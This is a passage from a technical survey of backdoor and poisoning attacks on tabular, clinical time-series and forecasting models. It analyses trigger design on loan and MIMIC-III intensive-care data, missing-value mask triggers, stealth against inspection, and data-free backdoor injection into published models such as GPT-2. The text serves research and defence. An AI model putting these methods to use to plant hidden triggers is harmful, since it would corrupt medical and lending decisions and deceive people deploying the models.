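SAINT again resisted the attack, whose success rate never rose above 75% even when every aspen record in the training set carried the trigger. SAINT's clean accuracy began to fall once more than half of those records carried it. Pleiter and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the aspen class, which limits how many records the attacker can poison.

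On HIGGS and the loan data, the clean-label attack matched the dirty-label attack at about twice the poisoning rate. If that rate is again a share of the target class, the attacker would have needed about as many poisoned records with correct labels as with changed ones, because each class makes up roughly half of the data.

One possible reason is that the loan and physics models are often wrong. The loan models are only about 67% accurate, so the other columns fail to predict many labels, and a value that always appears with the target label adds useful information. It adds less for the forest models, which are about 95% accurate.

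### Important or unimportant columns

An attacker who can poison only a little data has to choose the trigger columns well, and the two papers give opposite advice. Xie and colleagues compared triggers in six unimportant and six important columns of the loan data. After the attack and 20 rounds of further training, the trigger in unimportant columns still succeeded 85.72% of the time, compared with 0% for the trigger in important columns. They also found that image triggers faded faster in the middle of the picture, where the main object usually appears.

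The attack also raised the importance of the unimportant columns from between 1 and 8 in a clean model to between 28 and 82 in the poisoned one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Pleiter and colleagues found the opposite on their synthetic data, which they built to isolate the effect of importance. It has five columns that help to predict the label and five that contain only noise, all with similar distributions. The more important the column, the better it worked as a trigger. The same was true on HIGGS, but the forest data had no clear pattern. On the loan data, the least important columns often worked better than the most important ones for SAINT and FT-Transformer, but importance had no apparent connection to how well a trigger worked across all 60 numerical columns.

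The two papers measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. The figures of 85.72% and 0% describe how much of a backdoor survives when honest participants keep training the model. Their training constantly adjusts the parts of the model that handle important columns, which probably erases a backdoor there first. In the attack by Pleiter and colleagues, the poisoned records stay in the training set until the end, so there is no later training without them that could erase the backdoor.

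The important columns also differed greatly, even though both papers used Lending Club data. In Xie and colleagues' version, the important columns include the outstanding principal and the total paid so far. These nearly reveal the loan's status, and a model without them is much less accurate. Pleiter and colleagues removed columns that investors could not see before a loan was issued. Their most important columns were the grade, sub-grade, interest rate, term and the borrower's debt-to-income ratio, which predict repayment only moderately well.

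Feature importance is also unreliable when columns contain similar information. The loan grade ranked first in XGBoost, with a score of 0.518, but 46th in LightGBM, with 0.006. The grade, sub-grade and interest rate contain much of the same information, so a model can rely on one and nearly ignore the others. Averaging the scores over five models hides these differences, and the victim's model may rank the columns differently from the average.

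### The shape of a column

The distribution of a column's values also affects how well it works as a trigger. On HIGGS, FT-Transformer reached almost 100% attack success with a trigger on m_bb, a mass calculated from two particle jets, at a poisoning rate of 0.005%, or about 20 records. With a trigger on the angle of a jet, the model had not learned the backdoor even at 0.1%, 20 times that rate.

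The angle takes all values in its range about equally often. If the range has width *w*, the trigger lies 0.6*w* from the mean, and the standard deviation of such a column is *w*/√12. The distance in standard deviations is

$$\frac{0.6\,w}{w/\sqrt{12}}\approx 2.1$$

whatever the units. Many real angles also lie close to the top of the range, just below the trigger. By contrast, most values of the mass sit in a narrow band with a long tail above it. The trigger value is 10.757, more than 12 times the most frequent value of 0.877, so almost no clean record is anywhere near it.

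Aspect, the compass direction that a slope faces, is an even worse trigger column. It is the eighth most important column in the forest data, but its values cluster at both ends of the range. A trigger value just past the upper end is therefore close to many clean rows with other labels. At low poisoning rates, the attack's success rate on FT-Transformer with this trigger was close to zero.

Shape may also explain part of Xie and colleagues' result on unimportant columns. Most borrowers have no tax liens or bankruptcies, so a trigger value of 100 or 20 is far from the value in nearly every real record. The important columns contain sums of money, which vary much more. Their comparison therefore varied shape along with importance, and it included only two sets of columns. Across both papers, only the synthetic data separate the two effects, and there triggers in important columns work better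 when the victim trains the model once.

An attacker who can poison 3% of the records and uses an out-of-bounds value does not need to choose the column carefully. If the attacker can poison fewer records, a column with a narrow, long-tailed distribution seems the safest choice. Pleiter and colleagues also tested three defences, one of which separated most poisoned records from clean ones. Tajalli and colleagues later found that the attack did much worse on census data, which mix numbers and categories.

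None of the loan triggers suits a borrower who wants a better decision, because the borrower doesn't choose these values. Lending Club sets the grade, sub-grade and interest rate, and bankruptcies and tax liens come from public records.

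## Triggers that follow measurements over time

A fixed value works poorly as a trigger in a hospital chart, which lists each measurement hour after hour. If an attacker set systolic blood pressure to 121 for two days, the constant readings would look unrealistic. Joe and colleagues instead shift the patient's real readings by amounts that drift over time as such readings usually do.

### The intensive-care records

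The attack targets a task that Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues prepared from MIMIC-III in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (2017). As in the attack on clinical notes, the model predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, but its inputs are measurements instead of notes. The dataset has 21,139 stays, 17,903 for training and 3,236 for testing, and 13.2% of them ended in death.

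Each stay is a grid of 17 variables by 48 hours, or 816 cells. If staff took several readings of a variable within an hour, the grid keeps the last one. Imputation fills an empty cell with the previous value, or with a preset normal value if there is none. Twelve variables, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, are continuous. The other five are ordered categories, such as scores for a patient's level of consciousness, and Joe and colleagues treat them as whole numbers.

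The attacker doesn't know which model the hospital will train or how it will prepare the data. In the main experiment, the attacker randomly picks patients who survived, adds the trigger to their charts and changes their labels to "died". After training, the same trigger should make the model predict death for other survivors.

### Building the trigger

For each variable, Joe and colleagues estimate a 48-by-48 covariance matrix. The entry in row 3 and column 5 measures how strongly the values at hours 3 and 5 vary together across patients, and the diagonal holds the variance at each hour. They then draw a series of 48 numbers from a normal distribution with this covariance.

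For height, all the entries are nearly equal, so any series drawn from them is nearly constant. Blood pressure readings are less similar the more hours apart they are, so a blood pressure series drifts.

The 17 series together form one trigger. The attacker scales it down and adds it to every poisoned chart, but only in cells that hold a real measurement. The other 57% of cells stay empty.

Suppose the trigger for systolic pressure begins with the six shifts below, and a nurse measured the patient in three of those hours.

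| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | +5 | +6 | +6 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Clean reading | 118 | | 124 | | | 121 |
| Poisoned reading | 123 | | 130 | | | 122 |
| Poisoned, gaps filled | 123 | 123 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 122 |
| Shift that reaches the model | +5 | +5 | +6 | +6 | +6 | +1 |

The last row differs from the trigger, and how it differs depends on the hours at which the patient had readings. The model has to learn one rule from hundreds of slightly different versions of the trigger.

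In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) found that the noise trigger needed 3% poisoning to reach 98% success on logistic regression, while a trigger made of missing values needed only 0.4%. They attribute the difference to the noise trigger's inconsistent pattern and the fact that noise can be added only to measured cells.

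### Measuring the size of a shift

To decide how far to scale the trigger down, Joe and colleagues measure each series of shifts *t* by its Mahalanobis distance

$$d(t)=\sqrt{t^{\top}C^{-1}t}$$

where *C* is the variable's covariance matrix. The inverse makes a shift count for more if it goes against the way the readings normally vary.

Take only two hours, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Then

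$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising both readings by 1 gives the shift (1, 1), with a distance of √(0.2/0.19), or about 1.03. Raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 gives the shift (1, −1), with a distance of √(3.8/0.19), or about 4.47. Both shifts have an ordinary length of √2, but the second has a larger distance because it moves the readings in opposite directions when they normally rise and fall together.

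Joe and colleagues scale each variable's series to a distance of at most 2:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\frac{2}{d(t_i)}\,t_i$$

They argue that a distance of 2 is small because 48-dimensional white noise, which has an independent random number for every hour, has an average distance of 6.89. For white noise, that figure is correct only if the variance is 1 and *C* is the identity matrix, so that the distance ignores correlation. Their own series also have an average distance of 6.89 before scaling, whatever the covariance, because multiplying by *C*⁻¹ in the formula cancels their correlations.

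The cap therefore shrinks a typical series to 29% of its original size (2/6.89). If systolic pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg between patients, the trigger typically changes a reading by about 6 mmHg.

White noise is much further from normal than 6.89 when the distance uses the covariance of real readings. For example, if neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further hour, white noise with the same variance as the readings has a distance of about 21 over 48 hours. Joe and colleagues therefore understate their case against white noise in their remark.

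### How well the attack works

Joe and colleagues attacked logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network with fully connected layers) and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in its running summary and what it discards). They poisoned 1% to 5% of the training data, used trigger strengths from 0.5 to 2, and repeated each experiment five times, each time with a new trigger and a new random choice of records.

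At a trigger strength of 2, the attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of patients who survived, the only group the success rate counts. Stronger triggers and more poisoning both raised the success rate. The AUC on clean charts stayed about the same as without poisoning. The reverse attack, which makes the model predict survival for patients who died, had similar success rates.

It may seem surprising that such small shifts work so well. A standard result from statistics helps to explain it. If readings follow a normal distribution, the best possible detector for a known trigger has an error rate of

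$$\Phi(-d/2)$$

where *d* is the trigger's Mahalanobis distance and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. For one variable with a distance of 2, the detector is wrong 16% of the time. If the 17 variables are independent, their squared distances add up, so the whole trigger has a distance of √(17 × 4), or about 8.2. The error rate falls to roughly 1 in 50,000.

Empty cells remove more than half of the trigger and reduce the distance to about 5.4, but an ideal detector would still have an error rate of only 0.3%. A model can recognise the trigger by combining all the variables, even though no single variable reveals it. At a strength of 0.5, the ideal detector's error rate rises to about 25%, which fits the finding that weaker triggers succeed less often. A real model does worse than the ideal detector because it has to learn the trigger from a few hundred examples.

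The LSTM was harder to attack than the other two models, though a stronger trigger and more poisoning raised the success rate to 100%. Joe and colleagues cite an earlier finding that measurements near the end of the 48 hours influence predicted mortality much more than the rest. They conjecture that only the late part of the trigger affects the LSTM, so most of the permitted distance is wasted. They did not test this, for example by putting the whole trigger in the last few hours.

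The researchers also tried adding the trigger after the software had filled in missing values, so that all 816 cells carried it. This attack succeeded more often, but they call it hypothetical because the attacker would need to know how the hospital fills in those values.

### Other ways to draw the noise

Joe and colleagues compared their trigger with white noise and with a trigger generated from a single covariance matrix for all 816 cells, which also captures how different variables move together. That matrix has 333,336 distinct entries, compared with 19,992 for the 17 separate matrices, and they warn that estimates of it can be unreliable.

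The paper compares the three triggers using pictures of poisoned charts. With its own trigger, rows that were almost constant stayed that way, while the other two triggers could make a chart look clearly different. The paper gives no success rates for those two.

The poor result for the full matrix is odd. The full matrix contains the 17 smaller matrices as blocks along its diagonal, so if both estimates come from the same charts, each variable's series should be equally smooth either way. The difference probably comes from an unreported detail of the estimation or scaling, so the result is weak evidence that an attacker should ignore the links between variables.

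Their own method ignores the relationships between variables because it draws each variable's series separately. The trigger may raise systolic pressure while lowering diastolic pressure, although the two usually rise and fall together. As in the two-hour example, this makes the poisoned chart more unusual than the separate distances for the two variables show.

The small shifts limit the damage. A blood pressure reading of 121 over 78 might become 127 over 74, which is still ordinary. An attacker could also avoid the problem by estimating one joint matrix for the two pressures, with 96 rows, instead of the full matrix.

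### How well hidden the trigger is

The evidence for stealth is also mostly visual. Joe and colleagues print clean and poisoned charts as coloured grids and point out that they are hard to tell apart. *BACKTIME* (2024), a paper on attacking forecasting models, lists "human unreadability" among the properties that distinguish time series from images and text. If people cannot read a grid of 816 coloured cells, their failure to spot a change in it is weak evidence of stealth. Joe and colleagues neither showed the charts to clinicians nor ran anomaly-detection software on them.

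A rough calculation suggests that a simple check for unusual charts would miss many poisoned ones and flag many clean ones. If a chart has 43% of its cells filled and its readings are normally distributed, its squared Mahalanobis distance from the average chart averages about 351, with a standard deviation of about 26 between patients. The trigger adds about 30, just over one standard deviation.

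The labels are easier to check than the readings. In a training set of 17,903 stays, 5% poisoning relabels about 895 survivors as deaths. This raises the recorded death rate from 13.5% to 18.5% and makes more than a quarter of the recorded deaths false. Anyone who knows the hospital's usual death rate could notice the increase.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive each label by comparing the date of death with the times of admission and discharge. An attacker who alters the original database would have to invent a date of death for each poisoned patient, and the hospital could compare those dates with its other records. An attacker who alters only the prepared files doesn't have to invent dates, but the files then no longer match the database.

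All these results come from one dataset of patients treated at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Data from a hospital that takes readings more often would have fewer gaps, which should make the trigger easier for a model to learn but would also give an inspector more of the trigger to find.

### A simpler trigger on the same records

Chang and colleagues tried a simpler attack on the same mortality task that did not use covariances over time. They added random noise with a mean of 0.1 to the numerical variables that can change during a stay and left constant ones, such as height, unchanged. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 94.05% of the time on logistic regression and had little effect on clean accuracy.

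This casts doubt on how much the temporal design contributes to the success rate. The formula for the ideal detector even suggests that the design could lower that rate. Noise that breaks the usual pattern has a larger Mahalanobis distance than a smooth trigger of the same size, so it should be easier for a model to learn. If so, following the usual pattern over time would make the trigger harder to learn as well as harder to notice.

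The logistic regression that Harutyunyan and colleagues built may be an exception, because it receives 714 summary figures instead of hourly values. These include the mean and maximum of each variable over the first or last quarter of the stay. White noise with a mean of zero would largely cancel out in the means, but a slow drift would survive. Joe and colleagues do not specify whether their logistic regression used these summaries.

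The 94.05% is also difficult to interpret because Chang and colleagues do not state the target label, the spread of the noise or whether they added noise to empty cells. The target label matters most. In another of their experiments on the same variables, logistic regression had an accuracy of 88.5% without poisoning. In their 2022 paper, Joe and colleagues report that 11.5% of test patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would also be right 88.5% of the time.

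The 94.05% result is strong if the target was death, but it would show very little if the target was survival, because the baseline trigger rate may already have been close to 100%. The survey's experiment on heart recordings used a label that causes false alarms, so death is slightly more likely than survival to have been the target here.

A proper comparison would require training the same model on each trigger separately, at the same poisoning rate, and running the same anomaly check on both sets of charts. Neither paper does this. For now, the argument for the temporal design is that it makes triggers more plausible, clearly so for variables such as height. It has not been shown to have a higher success rate.

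### Later attacks on time series

Chang and colleagues used a dataset of 8,528 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which track the heart's electrical activity. These recordings are a simpler target than an intensive-care chart because each one is a single signal, sampled 300 times a second. The trigger was a short cosine wave, and the target label was atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

When the wave covered 2% of a recording, the attack never succeeded at 1% poisoning but succeeded 97.67% of the time at 5% poisoning. Clean accuracy fell from 85.08% to 83.05%. When the wave covered 5% of the recording, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time at 10% poisoning.

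The attack was much weaker in federated learning with 100 participants. Its highest success rate was 71%, when half of the participants were attackers and each poisoned 40% of their data. When each attacker poisoned 10% of their data, raising the share of attackers from 30% to 50% lowered the success rate from 24.2% to 17.0%, although Chang and colleagues write that success rises consistently with more poisoning.

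Other researchers train a neural network to create the trigger instead of choosing a wave or drawing from a covariance matrix. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) argues that time series have fewer dimensions than images, so it is hard to make a trigger both effective and inconspicuous. Its generator produces patterns that resemble real series, and a universal version can poison new kinds of time series without further training. The attack in *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require access to the training data, because the attacker builds a substitute from an unrelated dataset.

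Much of the newest work concerns forecasting, where the model predicts future values instead of a class. The attacker chooses a sequence of false values as the target. *BACKTIME* introduced this attack for series with several variables. It creates triggers with a graph neural network, which passes information between linked items. This addresses the dependence between variables that Joe and colleagues left out.

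*BACKTIME* could control forecasts of 12 time steps, and *BadTime* (2025) extends the attack to longer ones. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the false values appear some time after the trigger, which would make them harder to trace to it. *Mind the Intention* (2026) applies the idea to electricity networks, where the attacker wants to disrupt the operations that depend on a forecast, not just make the forecast wrong.

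These papers offer alternatives to two of Joe and colleagues' choices. An attacker no longer has to draw each variable's trigger separately, and may not need the hospital's data. But the papers do not show that the newer triggers would work on an intensive-care chart. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for forecasting models, notes that attacks on time-series classification have mainly targeted physiological and activity signals. Sensors usually record such signals at short, regular intervals. An intensive-care chart has gaps, which would break up a trigger from a neural network just as they break up Joe and colleagues' trigger.

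## Triggers made of missing values

When Joe and colleagues added noise to hospital charts, they left the empty cells unchanged because an unrealistic pattern of gaps could reveal the attack. In their 2022 paper, they use the pattern of missing values as the trigger. This is possible because many models receive information about which values are missing.

### Why gaps carry information

In intensive care, a doctor who suspects shock will order a lactate test, so the order alone suggests that the patient may be seriously ill. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, studied 36 laboratory tests in MIMIC-III and found fewer gaps in the records of sicker patients. A logistic regression trained on which tests staff had done, but not on the results, predicted death within 30 days of leaving intensive care with an AUC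 of 0.68, where random guessing gives 0.5.

Imputation hides this information because a copied value looks the same as a measured one. Developers therefore often give the model a mask as well (1 for measured, 0 for filled). *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016) argued that gaps were an underused source of predictive power. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2016) gave recurrent networks both the mask and the time between measurements.

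Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, measured how much masks help. They trained a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but simpler, on intensive-care records with and without masks.

| Prediction | AUC without mask | AUC with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Length of stay (threshold of three days) | 0.737 | 0.814 |
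| Sepsis at any time during the stay | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | 0.766 | 0.757 |

For death in hospital, the outcome that Joe and colleagues' attack manipulates, the gain was only 0.012, and the confidence intervals overlap. For hourly predictions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the model with the mask detected the condition earlier but raised more false alarms and did slightly worse overall.

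*Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) reports a more consistent benefit. Adding the mask improved every tested imputation method's average result across 13 prediction tasks. Developers therefore have good reason to use masks, although a hospital that only predicts deaths might lose little by leaving them out.

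### Replacing the mask

Joe and colleagues attack the MIMIC-III mortality task again. The attacker converts a patient's raw record, a list of readings taken at irregular times, into the usual hourly grid of 816 cells. Imputation fills this grid and produces a mask of the same size.

The attacker then replaces this mask with a trigger mask and edits the readings to match, deleting a reading where the mask changes from 1 to 0 and entering the value imputation would have given where it changes from 0 to 1. The attacker then converts the grid back into a raw record and changes its label.

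When the hospital's software converts this record back into a grid, it automatically produces the trigger mask, so the attacker doesn't need access to the mask that the model receives.

Take three hours and two variables. In each cell of this table, the first entry is for diastolic pressure and the second for temperature.

| Hour | Clean record | Clean mask | Trigger mask | Poisoned record | Clean record, imputed | Poisoned record, imputed |
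|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | –, 37.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | –, 37.1 | 59, 37.1 | 59, 37.1 |
| 2 | 78, – | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 78, 37.1 | 78, 37.1 | 78, 37.1 |
| 3 | 74, 37.6 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | –, 37.6 | 74, 37.6 | 78, 37.6 |

The attacker adds a made-up temperature of 37.1 at hour 2 and deletes the diastolic pressure of 74 at hour 3. The 59 in the first diastolic cell is the software's preset value.

Two of the six mask cells change, but only one of the six imputed values does. The invented temperature equals the value the software would have entered anyway, so it affects only the mask. The deleted pressure affects both the mask and the imputed value, because the software now copies the 78 from hour 2.

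An attacker may need more than one edit to make a value missing. If a nurse took three readings within an hour, the attacker has to delete all three, because if only the last is deleted, an earlier one takes its place.

### Making the gaps look real

There are 2⁸¹⁶ possible masks. An attacker could pick one at random and keep the usual 57% of cells empty, but real gaps do not occur at random. For example, the same cuff measures systolic and diastolic pressure, so a chart normally has both or neither. A random mask would include exactly one of them in a share of

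$$2\times 0.43\times 0.57\approx 0.49$$

of the hours, or about 24 of the 48. Laboratory tests also go missing together. Sharafoddini and colleagues found seven groups of tests whose gaps had correlations of at least 0.95. One group consists of four liver tests, which doctors order together when they suspect liver disease.

Joe and colleagues therefore generate the trigger mask with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a real mask into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate copy of the mask. Training also pushes the lists towards a normal distribution, so the attacker can draw a random list from this distribution and have the decoder turn it into a new mask. The decoder has learned where gaps occur in real charts, so the new mask tends to have them in similar places. Ten passes through the training data were enough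 to train the autoencoder.

To check the result, Joe and colleagues compared 100 clean masks, 100 generated masks and 100 random ones. They used cosine similarity, which for two masks *a* and *b* is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{n_{ab}}{\sqrt{n_a\,n_b}}$$

where *n*ₐ and *n*_b are the numbers of measured cells in each mask and *n*ₐb is the number measured in both. Identical masks have a similarity of 1.

The two reported figures, 0.45 and 0.81, are the shares of mixed pairs (one clean mask and one generated mask) whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The first threshold is the median similarity between clean masks, which 50% of clean pairs and 45% of mixed pairs exceed. The second is apparently the similarity that 75% of clean pairs exceed, and 81% of mixed pairs exceed it. By this measure, generated masks resemble clean ones about as closely as clean ones resemble each other.

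Every poisoned chart has the same mask, which is a more obvious clue that this comparison misses. Two real patients would almost never have readings in exactly the same cells out of 816, so a search for identical masks in the training data would probably find the poisoned charts immediately, however realistic each one looks. The attacker could vary a few cells from chart to chart, but the model would then have a less consistent trigger to learn.

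Joe and colleagues conclude that manual inspection is very unlikely to reveal the attack. They base this on the similarity test and the appearance of the masks rather than on a trial with human inspectors.

### How well the attack works

Joe and colleagues attacked a linear model, a multilayer perceptron, an LSTM and a GRU. They repeated each experiment ten times, with a new trigger mask and a new random choice of charts each time. One version of the attack makes the model predict death for patients who survived, and the other makes it predict survival for patients who died.

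The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted deaths that are real, and recall is the share of real deaths that the model predicts. The curve shows how precision changes as a lower threshold for predicting death raises recall. Since 11.5% of the test patients died, random guessing gives an area of 0.115.

With 2% of the training data poisoned, the area fell by up to 0.45, and 5% poisoning made no significant difference to the result. Every attacked model did worse than guessing, because the trigger reverses the model's ranking of patients. In the version that targets survivors, all survivors in the test set carry the trigger and none of the patients who died do. If the model ranks every survivor as a higher risk than every patient who died, the area is

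$$1+\frac{1-p}{p}\ln(1-p)\approx 0.06$$

where *p* is the share of deaths, 0.115. The attacked models therefore ended up between 0.06 and 0.115, so the one that lost 0.45 must have started between 0.51 and 0.57. It lost nearly all the performance it could lose.

On clean charts, the area fell by only about 0.01 on average. The predicted probabilities also stayed about as reliable as before. Joe and colleagues found that the calibration curves of the poisoned and clean models, which plot actual death rates against predicted ones, differed by at most 0.04.

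The attack harmed the model's performance on clean data when Joe and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and took all the poisoned charts from patients who died. Deaths make up 13.5% of the training data, so the attacker relabels 5/13.5, or 37%, of them as survivals, which leaves the model too few deaths to learn from. Poisoning 2% of the data relabels only 15% of the deaths and is enough for the attack to work.

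### Comparison with the noise trigger

The mask trigger reached a 98% success rate on the linear model with 0.4% of the charts poisoned (about 72), while the noise trigger needed 3% (537).

It may seem odd that a linear model learns the mask so easily, since it cannot give a combination of cells its own weight. But it can add up evidence from all 816 cells. Suppose it gives a weight of +1 to each cell that is 1 in the trigger mask *t*, and −1 to each cell that is 0. A chart with mask *m* then gets the score

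$$\sum_i(2t_i-1)\,m_i=|t|-D(m,t)$$

where |*t*| is the number of ones in the trigger mask and *D* is the number of cells in which the two masks differ. The trigger mask itself gets the highest possible score, and every differing cell costs one point. In the small example, the trigger mask scores 4 and the clean mask scores 2. With 816 cells, most real masks differ from the trigger in many places, so the gap between the scores is much larger. A model that receives only summaries of the mask would not have this advantage.

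The noise trigger gives the model a weaker signal because it differs from chart to chart and adds to values that already vary.

The comparison favours the mask trigger in one respect. Joe and colleagues limited the size of the noise so that readings stayed plausible, but they set no limit on how many readings the attacker may delete or invent. If a chart and the trigger mask both have *n* measured cells and a cosine similarity of *c*, the attacker has to change

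$$2n(1-c)$$

cells. For a chart with the average 351 measured cells and a similarity of 0.8, that is about 140 cells, half of them deletions and half inventions. The noise trigger leaves the number and timing of readings as they were. A fairer test would compare the two triggers at an equal risk of detection, for example by running the same anomaly check on both.

Joe and colleagues also present the mask trigger as simpler because it requires no knowledge of clinical variables. This is true of a random mask, but to generate a realistic one, the attacker needs enough real charts to train the autoencoder, just as the noise attack needs real charts to estimate covariances.

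### Attacking only heavier patients

A backdoor normally works on anyone whose record has the trigger. Joe and colleagues tried to restrict theirs to patients who weigh more than 80 kg. They first added the trigger only to these patients' charts and changed their labels. The attack also affected lighter patients, because the training data had no examples of lighter patients with the trigger and their original labels.

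They therefore added decoys, which are charts of lighter patients with the trigger mask and the correct label. They poisoned 2.5% of the lighter patients' data this way. The decoys encouraged the model to use weight and the trigger together, and the attack became more specific to heavier patients. When the target label was death, all four models did worse than guessing on the heavier group. When it was survival, the linear model and the multilayer perceptron did not do worse than guessing.

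The linear model is poorly suited to this attack because the trigger adds the same amount to its score whatever the patient weighs, so the trigger cannot affect heavy patients alone. This limitation does not explain the result for the multilayer perceptron, which can combine the trigger with the patient's weight.

Decoys have correct labels, so a hospital that checks labels against dates of death would find nothing wrong with them. But the attacker has to edit more charts to create them, and they leave more identical masks in the data.

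### Models that do not receive a mask

Joe and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is hard to carry out on models that do not use masks. They did not measure how much of the trigger would survive imputation alone, so what follows is inferred from how imputation works.

Invented readings would have no effect, because they equal the values that imputation supplies. Deleted readings would be only slightly detectable, because imputation replaces each one with a copy of the reading before it. A linear model cannot check whether two neighbouring values are equal. A recurrent network might learn to, but stable patients also have equal consecutive readings. Scattered gaps would therefore probably make a weak trigger.

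Emptying a whole variable should work better. If a poisoned chart has no diastolic readings, the software fills in 59 for all 48 hours. The missing values then become a fixed-value trigger, which a model can learn without a mask. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that powerful models, such as tree-based ones, can learn to recognise cells filled with a constant. More elaborate filling methods, which predict each missing value from the other columns, hide the gaps better because the filled values differ from patient to patient.

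Some tree-based models need neither imputation nor a mask. In the method that Perez-Lebel and colleagues favour, each split sends all records with a missing value to whichever side gives the lower error. A split can also separate the missing values in a column from the measured ones. In their benchmark, only much slower methods that average 100 models predicted better.

Such a tree can isolate a missing value with one split and a combination of missing values with a few. An attacker could probably use a trigger of two or three missing values, as long as few clean records have the same combination. Joe and colleagues did not test trees, so this is also an inference.

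*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a neural network for tables that accepts missing values without imputation. Its training data include artificial tables in which values are more likely to be missing for one class than for another. The network can therefore learn to use missing values as evidence, which a backdoor triggered by missing values also requires.

### Producing the gaps

The attacker has to edit readings twice, first in the training data and later in the chart of the patient whose prediction they want to change. The second edit requires control over two days of records if the trigger covers 816 cells.

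Deleting a reading is less risky for an attacker than inventing one, because staff often skip measurements, whereas an invented blood test has no matching order or sample. Invented readings also repeat the previous value exactly, so a chart with many of them may look unusually steady.

*Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) considers sensors that sign their readings cryptographically. An attacker can withhold these readings, but inventing them is nearly impossible. Under this restriction, Joe and colleagues' trigger could include gaps but not invented readings. The rest of the mask would differ from patient to patient, so the trigger would be less consistent and probably harder to learn.

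A trigger made of only a few missing values would avoid this problem, and an attacker might be able to activate it without access to any system. For example, a loan applicant could leave three optional fields blank. This would suit an attacker who can poison a lender's training data but cannot edit application records later.

No later backdoor attack seems to use missing values as its trigger. The closest work hides values in the training data to distort what a model learns overall. Koyuncu and colleagues' 2023 attack misleads algorithms that infer cause and effect from data. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to ordinary prediction, with an attack that makes an important column appear irrelevant.

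In an example with two columns, an attacker hid the first column's value in 8.4% of the records, and the victim filled the gaps with the column's mean. The resulting logistic regression gave the first column a weight close to zero, although its accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%. On four real datasets, the attack always succeeded when the attacker knew how the victim handled missing values, while hiding the same number of values at random never succeeded.

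This attack has no trigger and changes the model for everyone, so it is ordinary poisoning rather than a backdoor. But it works on models that receive only imputed values, the case that Joe and colleagues left open.

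## Backdoors added by fine-tuning on an unrelated dataset

To plant the triggers described so far, an attacker has to alter the victim's training records. Banks and hospitals rarely share such records, but a developer may still publish the finished model. *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* (Lv, Yue and colleagues, 2023) shows how to add a backdoor to a finished model without any of its training data.

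In the attack scenario, a developer uploads a model to a marketplace such as Hugging Face. The attacker, who might work for the marketplace, downloads the model, adds a backdoor and uploads the altered copy. A user deploys this copy, and the attacker activates the backdoor by submitting an input with the trigger. The attacker can read and change every weight, but has little computing power and no data related to the model's task.

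Developers sometimes publish a few sample records to demonstrate a model. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, would not work well on so few records because the model would overfit them or forget much of what it had learned. Lv and colleagues therefore use a substitute dataset, which is large and may be unrelated to the task. To attack a model that predicts people's incomes, they used records describing plots of forest.

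### Preparing the substitute data

The attacker begins by discarding redundant records, which makes the later fine-tuning faster. Lv and colleagues define the similarity of two records as

$$s(x_i,x_j)=\cos(x_i,x_j)\cdot\cos\big(f(x_i),f(x_j)\big)$$

where *f*(*x*) stands for the logits, the raw scores that the original model computes before it turns them into probabilities. Two photographs therefore count as near-duplicates only if their pixels are alike and the model also scores them alike.

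The software splits the substitute data into batches and picks a random record in each. It then keeps the record least similar to that one, then the record least similar to the one just kept, and so on until it has enough. For GPT-2, a language model, discarding 98% of the data cut the time needed to add a backdoor from 87.74 hours to 2.05 hours. The attack still succeeded every time, and clean accuracy barely changed.

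This procedure doesn't guarantee variety, because it compares each candidate only with the last record kept. It can alternate between two groups of near-identical records and keep many from both. The formula can also fail on tables because, unlike pixel values, which are never negative, a standardised column is negative wherever the value is below average. If two records are exact opposites in both their columns and their logits, each cosine is −1 and the product is 1, the same score as for two identical records.

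The attacker then writes the trigger into some of the remaining records and fine-tunes only the later layers of the model. This takes less computation than retraining the whole model and may also work better. On an image classifier, Lv and colleagues got a success rate of 99.71% by retraining only the last block of layers and 94.29% by retraining all the layers.

### Two goals in one loss

The altered model *f*′ has to give the target label to records with the trigger and otherwise behave like the original model *f*. Lv and colleagues combine these goals in the loss

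$$\sum_{x\in D_{\text{clean}}}\mathcal{L}\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)+\lambda\sum_{\hat{x}\in D_{\text{trigger}}}\mathcal{L}\big(f'(\hat{x}),y_t\big)$$

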